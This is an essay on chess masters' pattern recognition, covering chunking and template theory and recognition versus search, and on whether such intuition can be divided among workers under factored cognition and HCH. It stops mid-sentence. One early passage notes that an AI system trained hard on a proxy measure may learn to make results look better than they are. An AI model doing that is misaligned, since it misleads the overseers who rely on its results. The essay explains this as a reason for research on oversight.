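# Expert pattern recognition and whether intuition can be divided among workers

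## What the question is and the ideas it rests on

Expert intuition is the ability of experienced people to reach a good judgement quickly, without working through the steps that would justify it. A chess master glances at an unfamiliar position and a strong move comes to mind. Mathematicians describe something similar, and Srinivasa Ramanujan's flashes of insight are the famous case. One long-standing explanation, recognition, is that the expert has learned a great many patterns over years of practice, each tied to a response, and that a situation matching a stored pattern brings its response to mind without step-by-step reasoning. A person's pattern library is everything they have learned to recognise in a field, together with those responses.

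Factored cognition is the idea that people can break complex thinking into small, mostly independent tasks and give each one to a separate worker. It comes from research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The chess master's intuition seems hard to divide this way. Suppose a thousand people who have never played seriously each see a fragment of the position for fifteen minutes. Could they together find the move that the master finds in a few seconds? They would have 250 hours in total, but none of the master's years of practice.

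### Many short thoughts

*Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research organisation Ought, starts from a thought experiment in which a person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. The person can also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who are equally able and have fifteen minutes each, but run so fast that their answers come back at once. Each copy can delegate to 100 more copies, and so on. One layer of assistants adds up to about 25 hours of thought. With three layers, just over a million people, each thinking for no more than fifteen minutes, provide some 250,000 hours of thought, or nearly 29 years around the clock.

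HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", takes this nesting to its limit. A person receives a question and may put subquestions to a machine, which answers each one exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. This recursive definition describes an infinite tree of copies of the person. HCH can't be built, but Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who introduced it in 2016, wanted a precise stand-in for a person's considered judgement. A commenter on the essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* likened HCH to an infinite bureaucracy, in which underlings think briefly and have underlings of their own. In the commenter's words, "Nobody in HCH thinks for a long time", though a person and everyone below them may together think for a very long time. It is far from obvious that many short thoughts can equal one long one. Defenders of HCH don't strictly need this to be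 true, as long as a large team of non-experts can be as capable as an expert by some route.

A small example makes the tree less abstract. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, consider someone who must choose between two designs for a public transit system. Part of their breakdown, slightly reworded, runs as follows:

- Which design is more useful?
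  - Which routes or groups of riders does each design serve badly?
  - How many people would each carry, judging from how many travel now?
- Which design costs more?
  - What did comparable projects cost, and how does this one differ from them?
- What could go wrong with each design?

The worker who looks up comparable projects doesn't need to know that anyone is choosing between two designs. The person at the top never studies ridership figures and only has to weigh the workers' answers. This is still substantial work because it includes value judgements about which risks are acceptable and how to trade present costs against future ones.

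In a talk of May 2018, Ought described a concrete version of the set-up. Each worker gets a workspace with one question in it, and can reply, write notes on a scratchpad or ask subquestions, which go to other workers. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces. Together, this isolation and the short time limit prevent workers from building up hidden understanding. Because plain text is limiting, workers can pass pointers, which are references to a long document or list that the next worker opens only as far as necessary. With pointers, the scheme can run any algorithm. If it fails on a problem, then, the reason is that workers on short tasks could not come up with the right procedure, not that the tree could not carry it out.

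### Amplification and distillation

Trees of this kind grow exponentially with depth, so running a deep one with people is impractical. Amplification and distillation is a way to get the benefit of a deep tree without running it. In the amplification step, a person H receives a question Q and asks a model X a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, then gives an overall answer A. In the distillation step, X trains on the pairs (Q, A) and learns to produce A directly from Q. The cycle then repeats with the improved X as the helper.

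At the start, X answers at random, so H effectively works alone. X then learns to answer the questions H can answer unaided. With X handling the easy parts, H can answer slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those too, and the process repeats. OpenAI, where the three researchers worked, said it hoped to end up with a fully automated system that solves highly composite tasks, even though there was no direct training signal for those tasks at the start.

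A similar method has worked in board games. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explains that the Go program AlphaGo Zero chose its moves using 1,600 steps of search guided by a neural network, and that the network was trained to pick the good move directly, without the search. A better network made the search stronger, which gave the network a better target. This is close to the chess puzzle, because training on the results of slow search produced something that looks like quick recognition. But Go has an external measure of success in who wins the game, whereas the aim of iterated amplification is defined only by how H splits questions and combines answers.

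Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five toy problems. One involves a shuffling rule σ on up to 64 items: where does item x end up after k applications of σ? The breakdown halves the problem each time,

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)),

with one extra application of σ when the number is odd. To find where x lands after ten shuffles, ask where it lands after five, then ask where that item lands after five more. X learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on the true answers, and at about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits the questions, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

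The result is encouraging for the training loop but provides almost no evidence about intuition. A hand-written algorithm stood in for the human, and Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. The part of the system that split the questions received only small pieces of the material, but X processed all of it, so the workers were not short-context in the sense of each seeing only a small part of the problem.

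X doesn't keep the decomposition tree after training either, and it may solve the task in a completely different way, including by heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as a strength, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient. But whether people can divide this thinking is then a different question from whether a model can learn it from divided thinking, because a model that learns it does the recognising as a single system.

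### Why anyone wants thinking in small steps

One reason to break tasks down is that some are too big for any person to judge. A model could be trained on how transit systems turn out, but each result would take ten years to arrive. The usual shortcut is to use a measure available now, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system trained hard to improve that measure may learn to make results look better than they are. Breaking the task down could provide a training signal from judgements that people can make.

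The other part is oversight. The primer that accompanies Ought's *Factored Cognition* places AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, people supervise the individual reasoning steps. At the other, they supervise only final results and leave the reasoning to whatever the optimisation finds. Whether a system is trying to help depends on how it reaches its decisions, which people can't see if they supervise only the results. Ought argued that in a system made of small steps that people have endorsed, any bad outcome would have to come through a chain of those steps. It claimed that this makes a much better starting point, not that it guarantees good behaviour.

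Distillation weakens the argument somewhat. The trained network copies the tree's answers but not its steps, so the network people would use lacks the record that made oversight possible. Ought replied that overseers would also need tools for looking inside the network to check that it is a faithful copy.

Some builders of AI systems now split up work for reasons that have little to do with oversight. *OneDayAgent* (2026) presents an agent that turns long everyday requests into ordered lists of subtasks, because a single unbroken run is easily overloaded. Later subtasks inherit the accumulated state of the task but not the full trace of earlier reasoning and actions. This isolation is much looser than Ought's, since every subtask keeps the original request as its goal, but it shares the problem that a worker can miss something when it gets a summary instead of the experience behind it.

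### Two hypotheses, one harder than the other

The claim that hard thinking can be factored is too vague to test. It splits into two more precise claims, one for HCH and one for debate, a training scheme in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

In an idealised debate the first debater gives an answer together with an explanation, meaning a list of statements s₁, …, sₙ plus the further statement that these together imply the answer. The opponent points to any one statement, the implication included. The first debater must then explain that statement in the same way or declare the debate over, at which point the judge tries to verify the statement on the table. If the judge can confidently verify it, the first debater wins. Any doubt counts for the opponent. All the explanations together form a tree, but the judge follows a single path down it and has to rule on a single leaf. The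 debate version of the factored cognition hypothesis reads: for every question, there exists a tree for the correct answer in which the judge can verify every leaf. ("Correct" has to mean the answer that the available information best supports. No tree of arguments will recover what Plato had for lunch on a given day.)

The HCH version is that HCH returns the correct answer to every question. This is more demanding than the debate version, because a good tree must exist and the workers must also find it. For example, a debater who knows the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers can open with the statement that, given any finite set of primes, one can construct a prime outside the set, and develop the rest of the proof from there. A person in HCH starts with only the question, and someone who has never seen the proof may well not think to ask about that construction.

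HCH can tolerate wrong turns. A worker can also ask the tree how to approach the problem before asking about the problem itself, which Ought considered in some ways the most important of its examples. At the extreme, HCH could try every possible decomposition. People disagree about whether to allow this. In its favor, a tree with two helpers per worker and 99 levels below the top contains about 10³⁰ workers, yet 99 rounds of amplification and distillation would be enough to imitate it if each round added one level perfectly. Against it, a learned model can imitate an enormous computation only if the same answers can be reached with less computation, and for blind search there may be no way to do that.

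The HCH version is where expert intuition bites. Knowing which subquestion is worth asking looks very much like the sort of thing experts recognise.

### What a worker brings and what a worker is shown

A worker can fall short because they lack context or prior knowledge. Context is what the worker can see during the task: the question, any notes, the answers to subquestions, and the documents that any pointers refer to. Prior knowledge is what the worker learned before the task, such as English, arithmetic, or perhaps chess from twenty years of play.

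Ought's examples show the difference. A worker who is asked why a novel's protagonist crashed the car, but doesn't have the novel, lacks context, and a pointer to the book solves the problem. A worker who is asked to describe a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry, but has never heard of the subject, is in a worse position, because fifteen minutes is too short to learn it even if every relevant textbook is one click away.

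The rules of factored cognition restrict the context each worker sees but do not by themselves restrict prior knowledge, so the same tree of workspaces can represent very different experiments. If every worker is a grandmaster, each workspace contains a complete library of chess patterns. Even if that tree plays well, the library has been copied into every workspace rather than divided among them. Similarly, a model that sees only a paragraph at a time and remembers nothing between tasks still brings everything it learned in training to each task.

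Ought thought that workers in a system meant to exceed human ability probably cannot rely on most of what people know about particular subjects. It gave the example of deciding whether two sentences contradict each other. Workers could judge this directly, but only in languages they speak. The alternative is to build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts, relying as little as possible on anyone's intuition about the language. Ought conceded that breaking the task down correctly in this way is substantially harder than doing the task itself.

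The hardest case Ought raised is a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader reaches it after many easier problems, having built up concepts and heuristics along the way. Workers with fifteen minutes each must replace that slow, mostly unspoken process with something explicit. The speaker admitted he was unclear how to do this, but suggested that workers start by translating the relevant pages into large linked structures of meaning, so that others could later ask whether one proposition implies another. He noted the resemblance to old-fashioned symbolic AI, which tried to write knowledge out as symbols and rules. He hoped factored cognition would differ because it can specify computations that would take an absurd amount of computing power, since a trained model will imitate them and nobody will have to run them. Fact-checking raised a related worry, because people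 who weigh evidence often rely on heuristics they find hard to put into words.

The question is whether a group of workers can match an expert who depends on a pattern library that took years to build. Each worker sees a small part of the problem for a short time, carries no memory between tasks and starts without the library. If the workers need the library, can someone supply it by splitting it among them, having them emulate it through explicit steps, or writing it down in a text they can consult? Or does it work only when each worker has a full copy, or when it stays inside one trained system that the others can query?

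## Chunks in chess memory, their number, and how one is found

Some of the best evidence for a pattern library comes from a memory test. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, showed chess players a position from a master game they didn't know for 2 to 15 seconds, then took it away and asked them to rebuild it on another board. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that after 2 to 5 seconds, de Groot's grandmaster put 93 per cent of the pieces on the right squares, while his weakest subject, a good club player, barely managed half. This gap stood out because de Groot had found no large differences in how much masters and weaker players search when they choose a move.

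When experimenters scatter the same pieces over random squares, masters lose nearly all of their advantage, which suggests that they don't simply have better memories. They seem to have the same limit as everyone else on short-term memory, the store for what a person has just seen or heard. If a master has room for about five items but can reproduce 20 or more pieces, each item must stand for four or five pieces, and that is possible only if he already knows the group. Similarly, fifteen letters are hard to remember in random order but easy if they spell three familiar words. A familiar group that an expert stores and recalls as one unit is called a chunk.

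### Three players and two tasks

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tried to identify these groups and where one ends and the next begins. They tested a master, a class A player (two rating classes below master) and a beginner. Because they tested only one master, his peculiarities could be mistaken for traits of masters in general. The positions came from published games between advanced players. The middle-game positions were from about the 21st move, with 24 to 26 pieces, and the endgame positions were from about the 41st, with 12 to 15. Chase and Simon also made random positions by scattering the pieces of real ones.

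In the copying task, the player rebuilt a position on a second board beside the original, glancing across as often as he liked. In the memory task, which was based on de Groot's, he saw the position for five seconds before a partition hid it, then placed the pieces he could remember. If he made mistakes, he looked for another five seconds and started again from an empty board. Chase and Simon used a video recording to time each placement to a tenth of a second.

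These are the averages after the first look:

| Positions | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle games, pieces correct out of 24 to 26 | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Endgames, pieces correct out of 12 to 15 | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Quiet puzzle positions, share correct | 81% | 49% | 33% |

The master needed three or four looks to get a middle game completely right. The beginner once needed 14.

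Sixteen pieces is well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's strongest players managed, probably because of the positions chosen. Some came from games between players below master strength, and several were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained that he couldn't get the sense of a position like that. Chase and Simon therefore added nine positions from a book of puzzles based on master games, none of them in mid-exchange, and all three players improved. The master recognised four of the nine games, always within a second, but he did only slightly better on those positions, with 83 per cent of the pieces right against 79 per cent in the others, so he wasn't relying mainly on his memory of particular games.

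On random boards, playing strength made no difference. All three players, including the master, did worse on them than the beginner had done on real positions. The endgame results are consistent with this, because endgames have less regular structure than middle games and so give the master fewer familiar groups to recognise.

### The two-second pause

In the copying task, a player has to look back at the position when he needs more information. Chase and Simon assumed that he takes in one chunk per glance, so they could see where a chunk might end by watching when he looked back. Pieces he placed after a single glance usually followed one another in less than two seconds. When he looked back first, the next piece took about three seconds on average.

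The memory task has no glances to count, but players also placed the pieces in quick bursts separated by longer pauses. Chase and Simon proposed that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk. In their account, the player accesses the next chunk during a pause, then retrieves its pieces from long-term memory in a few tenths of a second each. Fumbling with the pieces did not cause the pauses, since the results were the same when players named the pieces aloud or wrote them on a diagram.

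Chase and Simon made a stronger check by noting, for every two pieces a player placed in succession, whether one attacked or defended the other, whether they stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or a type. If long pauses mark the boundaries between chunks, two pieces placed within a burst should be closely related, and two pieces placed on either side of a pause should look more like a random pair.

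One example is the pawn chain, a diagonal line of pawns in which each pawn defends the next. Neighbours in a chain make up nearly all the pairs that have every relation on the list except attack. Such pairs were about 1.6 per cent of all possible pairs on the boards. In the memory task, they accounted for 18 per cent of the placements made within two seconds of each other, but 2.6 per cent of those made after a longer pause. Across all the combinations of relations, the frequencies in quick placements from memory correlated at 0.89 with those within a single glance in the copying task, while the frequencies after long pauses correlated at 0.87 with those expected by chance.

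In the theory, a chunk is a group of elements that a person stores as one unit in long-term memory and retrieves in a single act of recognition. In the experiment, it is a run of pieces that the player puts down with less than two seconds between consecutive pieces.

Other researchers later looked for chunks without relying on this rhythm. Some had players draw boundaries around the groups they saw in a diagram, and players were slower to recall pieces across a boundary than pieces within it. Peter Frey and Peter Adesman revealed positions a few pieces at a time. Players remembered more when each set was a chunk than when the pieces came column by column. They even remembered more than when they saw the whole position at once for the same total of 12 seconds.

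The 1973 master produced 77 chunks in 14 middle-game and puzzle positions. Of these, 60 were ordinary patterns: pawn chains, castled kings (the king sheltering behind a row of pawns near a corner), clusters of one colour such as two rooks defending each other, or mixtures of these. A few were more abstract. In 11 of the 18 strongest attacks in these positions, he grouped pieces that were attacking together, usually against the enemy king, though the pieces often had no direct connection.

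If everyone has the same number of places in short-term memory, as the theory assumes, a master should recall bigger chunks but not more of them. In the middle games, the master's first chunk was bigger, averaging 3.8 pieces against 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. But he also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per position compared with 5.7 and 5.3, which didn't fit the theory. Chase and Simon suggested that he might organise chunks into a larger structure, or might work out part of the position from his knowledge of where pieces usually stand.

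De Groot pointed out that someone who guessed in this way, by putting down the average position from master games, would get more than 44 per cent of the pieces right, which is not far below the class A player's score on the puzzles. Such guesswork can't explain the master's 81 per cent, though. De Groot's later work also indicated that masters owe their advantage to specific knowledge of typical formations, not to a general sense of which squares each piece tends to occupy.

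### Larger chunks and templates

Twenty-five years after the original study, Gobet and Simon (1998) described it in *Expert Chess Memory* as little more than exploratory. The master was in his mid-forties and out of practice. Players also picked up several real pieces at a time, so the number they could hold in one hand may have limited the apparent size of a chunk.

Gobet and Simon ran a new version on a computer with 26 players, five of them masters, who placed each piece separately with a mouse. The results supported the two-second boundary. Once they had subtracted the time needed to move the mouse, about 80 per cent of placements within one glance took less than two seconds, compared with about 1 per cent of those after a fresh glance. They also tried defining a chunk by chess relations alone, counting successive pieces as part of the same chunk if they shared at least two relations.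 For recalled positions from real games, this agreed with the timing method in 74 per cent of cases.

The masters recalled 92 per cent of the pieces in game positions, the experts (the class between master and class A) 57 per cent, and the class A players 32 per cent. The masters' largest chunks averaged about 17 pieces, whereas the 1973 master's largest chunk typically contained five. Occasionally a player's whole reconstruction was a single chunk. The masters recalled only about one chunk more than the class A players. Their advantage therefore came almost entirely from the size of their chunks, which largely removes the puzzle from 1973.

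A reviewer suggested that placing pieces one by one might have merged small chunks into large ones. Gobet and Simon replied that they saw no reason for this to happen more with masters than with class A players, whose largest chunks had at most six or seven pieces. Their reply is fair, but the jump from five to 17 pieces still suggests that the measured size of a chunk depends heavily on the apparatus.

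Gobet and Simon reviewed about a dozen experiments and found that masters keep a slight advantage on random boards, contrary to the 1973 result that became a textbook fact. After looking for ten seconds or less, masters place about 5.5 pieces correctly on average, and the weakest players about 2.6. Single experiments rarely detect this difference reliably because they test so few people. Chunking theory should predict the advantage, since a large library of chunks is more likely than a small one to match a few pieces on a random board by luck.

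Interruptions were a more serious problem for the original theory. If a master keeps only the labels of his chunks in short-term memory, filling that memory with something else should wipe out the position. Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position and gave some of them another task in the meantime. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8 per cent, and even finding the best move in a different position did not significantly impair it. In other experiments, masters saw several positions in quick succession and could recall four or five of them with some accuracy. Gobet accepts that these results seem at first to refute the theory, which held that five seconds was too short to store much in long-term memory.

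Gobet and Simon's answer was template theory. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots that a player can fill quickly. *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) gives the example of the Panov-Botvinnik Attack, a standard line in the Caro-Kann Defence opening. A master who glimpses a position of this type first recognises a few ordinary chunks, which bring the template to mind. From the core he knows where about a dozen pieces stand. He then corrects anything that differs in this game and fills the slots with the rest, perhaps three or four more chunks.

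In the theory, adding a detail to a template takes about a second, but building the template may take hours. Gobet and Simon expect masters to have several thousand templates and class A players to have few. A template also links to plans and typical moves for that kind of position. A master who has to remember five boards can hold one template for each, and much of each template is already in long-term memory.

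The main rival account is long-term working memory, proposed by Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch. They argue that experts train themselves to store new information directly in long-term memory, using a framework built for the purpose. Someone who memorises a shopping list by imagining each item in a different room of a familiar house is using a simple framework of this kind. For chess, the framework would be a mental board with 64 squares, and players would also connect what they see with what they already know.

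Gobet objects that if masters stored each piece under its square on a mental board, they would have to store up to 32 pieces in five seconds, or one about every 160 milliseconds. The other experts that Ericsson and Kintsch discuss need at least a second per item. The mental board should also work for random positions and endgames, but masters recall only 5.5 pieces from random positions, and Chase and Simon's master recalled about eight of the 12 to 15 pieces in endgames.

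Ericsson and Kintsch's theory fits the evidence better if players store whole patterns instead of single pieces. But Gobet points out that the explanation then rests mostly on recognising the patterns. He helped invent template theory, so he is not a neutral judge, though he acknowledges that the rival theory is loose enough to allow either reading. In both theories, the master's advantage depends on structures in long-term memory built over years of practice.

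### How a discrimination net finds a chunk

A library of many thousand patterns is useful only if its owner can find the right one almost immediately. The chunking theory explains this with a discrimination net, a tree of simple tests that sorts what a player sees to the matching chunk in memory. It comes from EPAM, a family of computer models of human learning and memory that Simon helped to develop. Gobet's program CHREST belongs to this family, and in 1996 he and Simon used a simplified version that works roughly as follows:

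1. The program fixes its simulated gaze on a square and picks out the pieces within two squares of it.
2. At the top of the tree, it checks one feature of this group, such as whether a white pawn stands on f2. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row.)
3. The result determines which branch it follows, and the next test might be for a pawn on g2. Further tests could look for a pawn on h2, a king on g1 and a knight on f3.
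4. When no further branch matches, the program has arrived at a node. The chunk stored there might consist of exactly these five pieces, which form a very common castled position.
5. The program moves its gaze to another square and repeats the process. Twenty such fixations correspond to about five seconds of human looking.

The castled position is one of Gobet and Simon's examples, but the order of the tests here is only illustrative. In the full theory, a player who reaches a node puts a pointer to it in short-term memory, and the pointer gives access to everything stored at the node.

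In the theory, recognition can be so fast because each test takes about ten milliseconds and the number of tests grows very slowly with the size of the library. In an evenly balanced tree of yes-or-no tests, which is tidier than a real net, each extra level doubles the number of endings, so 16 levels are enough for 2¹⁶ = 65,536 chunks. Sorting a group of pieces to one of them would take about 160 milliseconds.

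It also suggests that the two-second pause comes from moving from one chunk to the next while rebuilding a position, not from recognizing them. Masters can place about 70 per cent of the pieces correctly after seeing a position for one second.

The net grows through experience in two ways. If the program reaches a node and the board contains something the stored chunk lacks, it can add that detail to the chunk, which takes about one second. It can also create a new branch with a new node, which takes about eight seconds, the theory's estimate of the time needed to learn a chunk. Slots develop when many branches below a node test for the same kind of information, such as what stands on a particular square.

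Masters don't have to be conscious of the chunks they use. De Groot and Gobet found that masters who described a position afterwards often talked about the opening or the main plans but almost never mentioned clusters of pieces. They suggested that masters don't notice chunks because the chunks are so obvious to them, and that masters may have no words for many of them.

To guide play, a pattern library also needs responses. Chase and Simon proposed that every familiar chunk acts as the first half of a rule of the form "if this pattern is on the board, consider that move." In some positions of the French Defence, for example, masters find it self-evident that White's bishop should take the pawn on h7. The five-second task provides no direct evidence about these responses, because a player can remember where every piece stood without knowing which move to play.

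### How many chunks a master has

Nobody has counted a master's chunks, and the best-known estimate comes from MAPP, a program with which Simon and Kevin Gilmartin simulated the recall task in 1973. It recognised groups of pieces with a discrimination net and then rebuilt the position from them. It did better than a class A player but worse than masters. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from these results that a net would need between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks to match the strongest players. Other researchers usually quote this as 50,000. Simon and Chase compared the figure with the number of words a competent English speaker knows.

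An extrapolation of this kind is very sensitive to small errors. In the 1996 simulations, Gobet and Simon extended the net up to 70,000 nodes and found that the percentage of pieces recalled, R, rose with the logarithm of the number of nodes, N:

R = a + b log N,

where a and b are constants that differ between types of position. The formula accounted for more than 98 per cent of the variation. Solving for N gives

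N = exp((R − a)/b),

so every extra percentage point of recall multiplies the required number of chunks by the same factor. Even a modest mistake about how well masters recall a position, or about how closely the program resembles a person, could therefore change the estimate a great deal. The scoring in the 1996 simulations was also generous, because a piece counted as correct if any of the recognised chunks had it on the right square, and wrong placements cost nothing. The figure of 50,000 is best taken as an order of magnitude.

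The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the estimated number of chunks was far too high. As Gobet and Simon present his argument, a chunk might record only how pieces relate to one another, not their color or their location on the board. A king behind three pawns would then be a single chunk, for either color and in any corner. Holding believed that as few as 2,500 chunks could account for the results. On this view, a master's knowledge is also much more general, and presumably easier to state as a set of principles.

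Gobet and Simon tested whether chunks record only the relations between pieces by showing players mirror images of real positions. Reflecting a board from top to bottom swaps White's and Black's arrangements. Reflecting it from left to right moves most kings to the side of the board where they stand in only about 8 per cent of games. Both reflections preserve the relations between the pieces and, with rare exceptions, the value of the position. If chunks recorded only those relations, players should recall all the versions equally well.

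The experiment tested recall of chess positions with the left and right sides of the board either in their normal places or reversed. None of the 25 players, five of them masters, seemed to notice what kind of change had been made. The masters recalled 77.3 per cent of the pieces on normal boards but 62.9 per cent on reversed ones. The experts fell from 49.7 to 38.6 per cent and the class A players from 34.5 to 27.5. Overall, the reversal lowered recall by about 10.3 percentage points, close to the 11.4-point drop in a simulated net where every chunk was specific to its location.

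Pertti Saariluoma reached a similar conclusion by dividing boards into quarters. When he combined quarters from four different games but kept each one in its original place, players recalled the mixture about as well as a real position. When he moved all four quarters of one position to different places, recall fell nearly to the level of random boards. A pattern's location evidently matters a great deal. The patterns are also fairly local, since players did well even when the quarters came from different games.

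These experiments rule out the extreme version of Holding's view, in which location plays no part, but they do not establish that a master has 50,000 chunks. Masters still recalled almost 63 per cent of a reversed position, far more than of a random one. The simulation produced a similar pattern without any general chunks, but Gobet and Simon agree that masters have some general concepts, such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. A master with both specific and general chunks might have considerably fewer than 50,000 and still recall reversed boards less well than unreversed ones.

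The experiment is less informative about colour, because players recalled colour-swapped positions about as well as normal ones. But Gobet and Simon point out that ignoring colour would not halve Simon and Gilmartin's estimate, because the program behind it already stored identical White and Black patterns only once.

In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) accepted two of Holding's other criticisms, that the chunks in the original theory were too small and that the theory underestimated how quickly experts can store information in long-term memory. Making the chunks larger could raise the estimate of how many a master needs, because any particular arrangement of 15 pieces is very rare and a master who stored each one separately would need far more of them. Templates avoid this problem because a single core with open slots can cover many related positions. The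 number of chunks a master needs therefore depends partly on how flexible the large ones are.

At an estimated eight seconds each, learning 50,000 chunks would take roughly 400,000 seconds, or 111 hours. The full estimated range of 10,000 to 100,000 chunks would take about 22 to 222 hours. A worker with fifteen minutes could learn at most about 112 chunks.

Even the highest of these totals is far less than the ten or more years of practice that an expert needs according to the theory. This is partly because the eight seconds covers only storing a chunk, and a player must first come across patterns worth storing. Gobet adds that an expert also has to learn rules that connect patterns with moves, templates, and the links between all of these.

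## Whether chess masters find moves by recognition or by search

The recall experiments do not show whether a master finds moves by recognition or by search, which means trying out moves in his head and examining what follows. The difference matters for factored cognition because a search is fairly easy to divide among workers, with each taking one line of play. If masters win mainly by searching further than others, a large team of weak players might manage without a pattern library.

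### Choosing a move aloud

De Groot (1978), in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, describes experiments from 1938 to 1943 in which he gave players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as if the game were their own. His subjects included six grandmasters (among them the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe), four masters, two women's champions of the Netherlands, and ten weaker players, some of them ordinary club players. He ran some sessions on the ships carrying players to and from the 1939 team tournament in Buenos Aires.

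Nineteen players saw position A, which came from one of de Groot's own games. White has 56 legal moves and can win by capturing a knight with a bishop. Proving the win takes long analysis, but a few short lines are enough to show that the capture is good. Black can recapture in three ways. Two lose material within a few moves, and the third ties down a black knight and blocks a bishop. The grandmasters needed no more analysis than this. Most of the weaker players didn't think of giving up a strong attacking bishop for a knight, and many never mentioned the move.

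De Groot turned each transcript into a sequence of the moves the player examined, so he could count them. One club player examined only four different moves in 16 minutes but made ten fresh starts, often returning to a move after looking at another. Players of every strength did this when they found a choice difficult.

He then compared five of the grandmasters with five experts, the class just below master. These are the averages for position A:

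| Measure | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Fresh starts | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Longest line examined, counting each side's moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Moves mentioned in total | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Moves mentioned per minute | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The grandmasters and the experts are hard to tell apart, except that the grandmasters worked a little faster and chose very different moves. On de Groot's scale of move quality, four of the grandmasters' moves scored 9 and the fifth scored 7, while no expert's move scored above 6. He judged that four of the grandmasters would almost certainly have won the game and that all five experts missed their chance to win.

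De Groot expected masters to calculate deeper than weaker players, but they didn't. He concluded that a master knows almost at once which direction to search in, because of connections built up over years of play. Gobet notes that de Groot divided what players learn this way into knowledge, which they can put into words, and intuitive experience, which they cannot.

This influential finding rests on five players in each group and one position. The grandmasters' longest lines ran from 5 to 10 moves and the experts' from 3 to 10, so a sample this small could easily miss a real difference of a move or two in depth. One grandmaster, Euwe, mentioned 76 moves. Without him, the grandmasters' average would be about 25, below the experts'.

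The grandmasters also weren't trying very hard. De Groot reports that they concentrated on a position for no more than five to ten minutes, and Alekhine ended one session by implying that he would take more trouble in a serious game. The counts may therefore understate how much grandmasters search when the result matters. They may also miss thoughts that went by too quickly to report, since Alekhine's commentary was little more than a summary. But the grandmasters mostly found the winning move anyway, which is more impressive because they weren't trying hard.

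Later studies have corrected de Groot on how deeply players search. Gobet and Simon accept that stronger players search slightly deeper on average, though not wider. Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet went further in a 2004 paper subtitled "Skilled chess players search more and deeper".

Even so, any human search has to leave out almost all possible lines of play. If each side had about 50 legal moves at every turn, there would be 50⁶, or roughly 15.6 billion, ways to play the next six moves. De Groot's grandmasters mentioned 35 moves. A theory of chess skill has to explain how they discarded the rest so quickly and why the winning capture was usually among the moves they kept.

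### Playing against the clock

Recognition takes a fraction of a second and search takes much longer, so a shortage of time should hurt search more. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, used this reasoning to analyse three sets of blitz tournaments. In blitz, each player has five minutes for the whole game, or seven to eight seconds a move in a 40-move game. Although players had less than 5 per cent of the normal time, their blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variance in their ratings, a correlation of up to 0.9.

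The 81 per cent figure measures how closely differences between players at blitz match the differences in their ratings, not how much of chess skill is recognition. If hurrying lowered every player's performance by exactly 300 rating points, the match would be perfect even though everyone played much worse. A sample with a wide range of ratings also tends to give a higher correlation than one in which the players are of similar strength.

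Blitz also does not remove search entirely. Seven seconds is long enough to check a reply or two, and a player can save time on easy moves to spend on hard ones. Players who search well in slow games probably also search well in fast ones, so some of the 81 per cent could reflect search skill.

Burns also predicted that having less time would narrow the gap between players, but less so among stronger players. His data supported this, which suggests that the best players rely relatively heavily on fast processes.

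Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, concluded instead that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. They studied games at several speeds on an internet chess server, as well as world championship matches. In both, differences in skill predicted results less well as time limits became tighter.

This is good evidence that time matters at every level, but weaker evidence about search. Fast games contain more accidents, such as a slip of the hand or a loss on time in a winning position, and this added luck makes skill less predictive of results. Burns's result is also partly compatible with theirs, because blitz results can track ratings closely but still less closely than slow games do.

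Simultaneous play provides a cleaner test of how well a master can play in a hurry, because his opponents have plenty of time while he goes from board to board. In 1996, Gobet and Simon analysed Garry Kasparov's matches against several strong players at once. His performance was about 100 rating points below his usual level, which they took as evidence that recognition accounts for most of a grandmaster's strength. In the Elo rating system, a player who is d points stronger than his opponent can expect to score

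E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. For d = 100 this is 0.64. The Kasparov of an ordinary tournament would therefore beat the hurried Kasparov by about 64 points to 36 over 100 games.

This is a large loss for someone who wants to be world champion. Van Harreveld and colleagues point out that it would have dropped the world's strongest player to about tenth place at the time, and to about sixtieth by the time they wrote. But experts are rated below 2200, and the hurried Kasparov was still more than 400 points above that, so he kept most of his advantage over them despite losing most of his thinking time.

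### The case for search

Holding's alternative to the chunking theory is SEEK, short for "search, evaluation and knowledge". According to SEEK, players choose a move by looking ahead and judging the positions they reach. General knowledge of chess guides both steps, rather than a store of specific chunks.

Holding and Reynolds tested players from novices to experts on random positions. Stronger players remembered the positions no better than weaker ones after seeing them for a few seconds, but they were better at finding the best move. Their advantage evidently did not depend on recognising the position.

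Gobet and Simon reply that Holding misread the theory he was attacking. Chase and Simon never dismissed search. They wrote that a master choosing his next move "is engaged in a forward search", and explained how recognition guides it:

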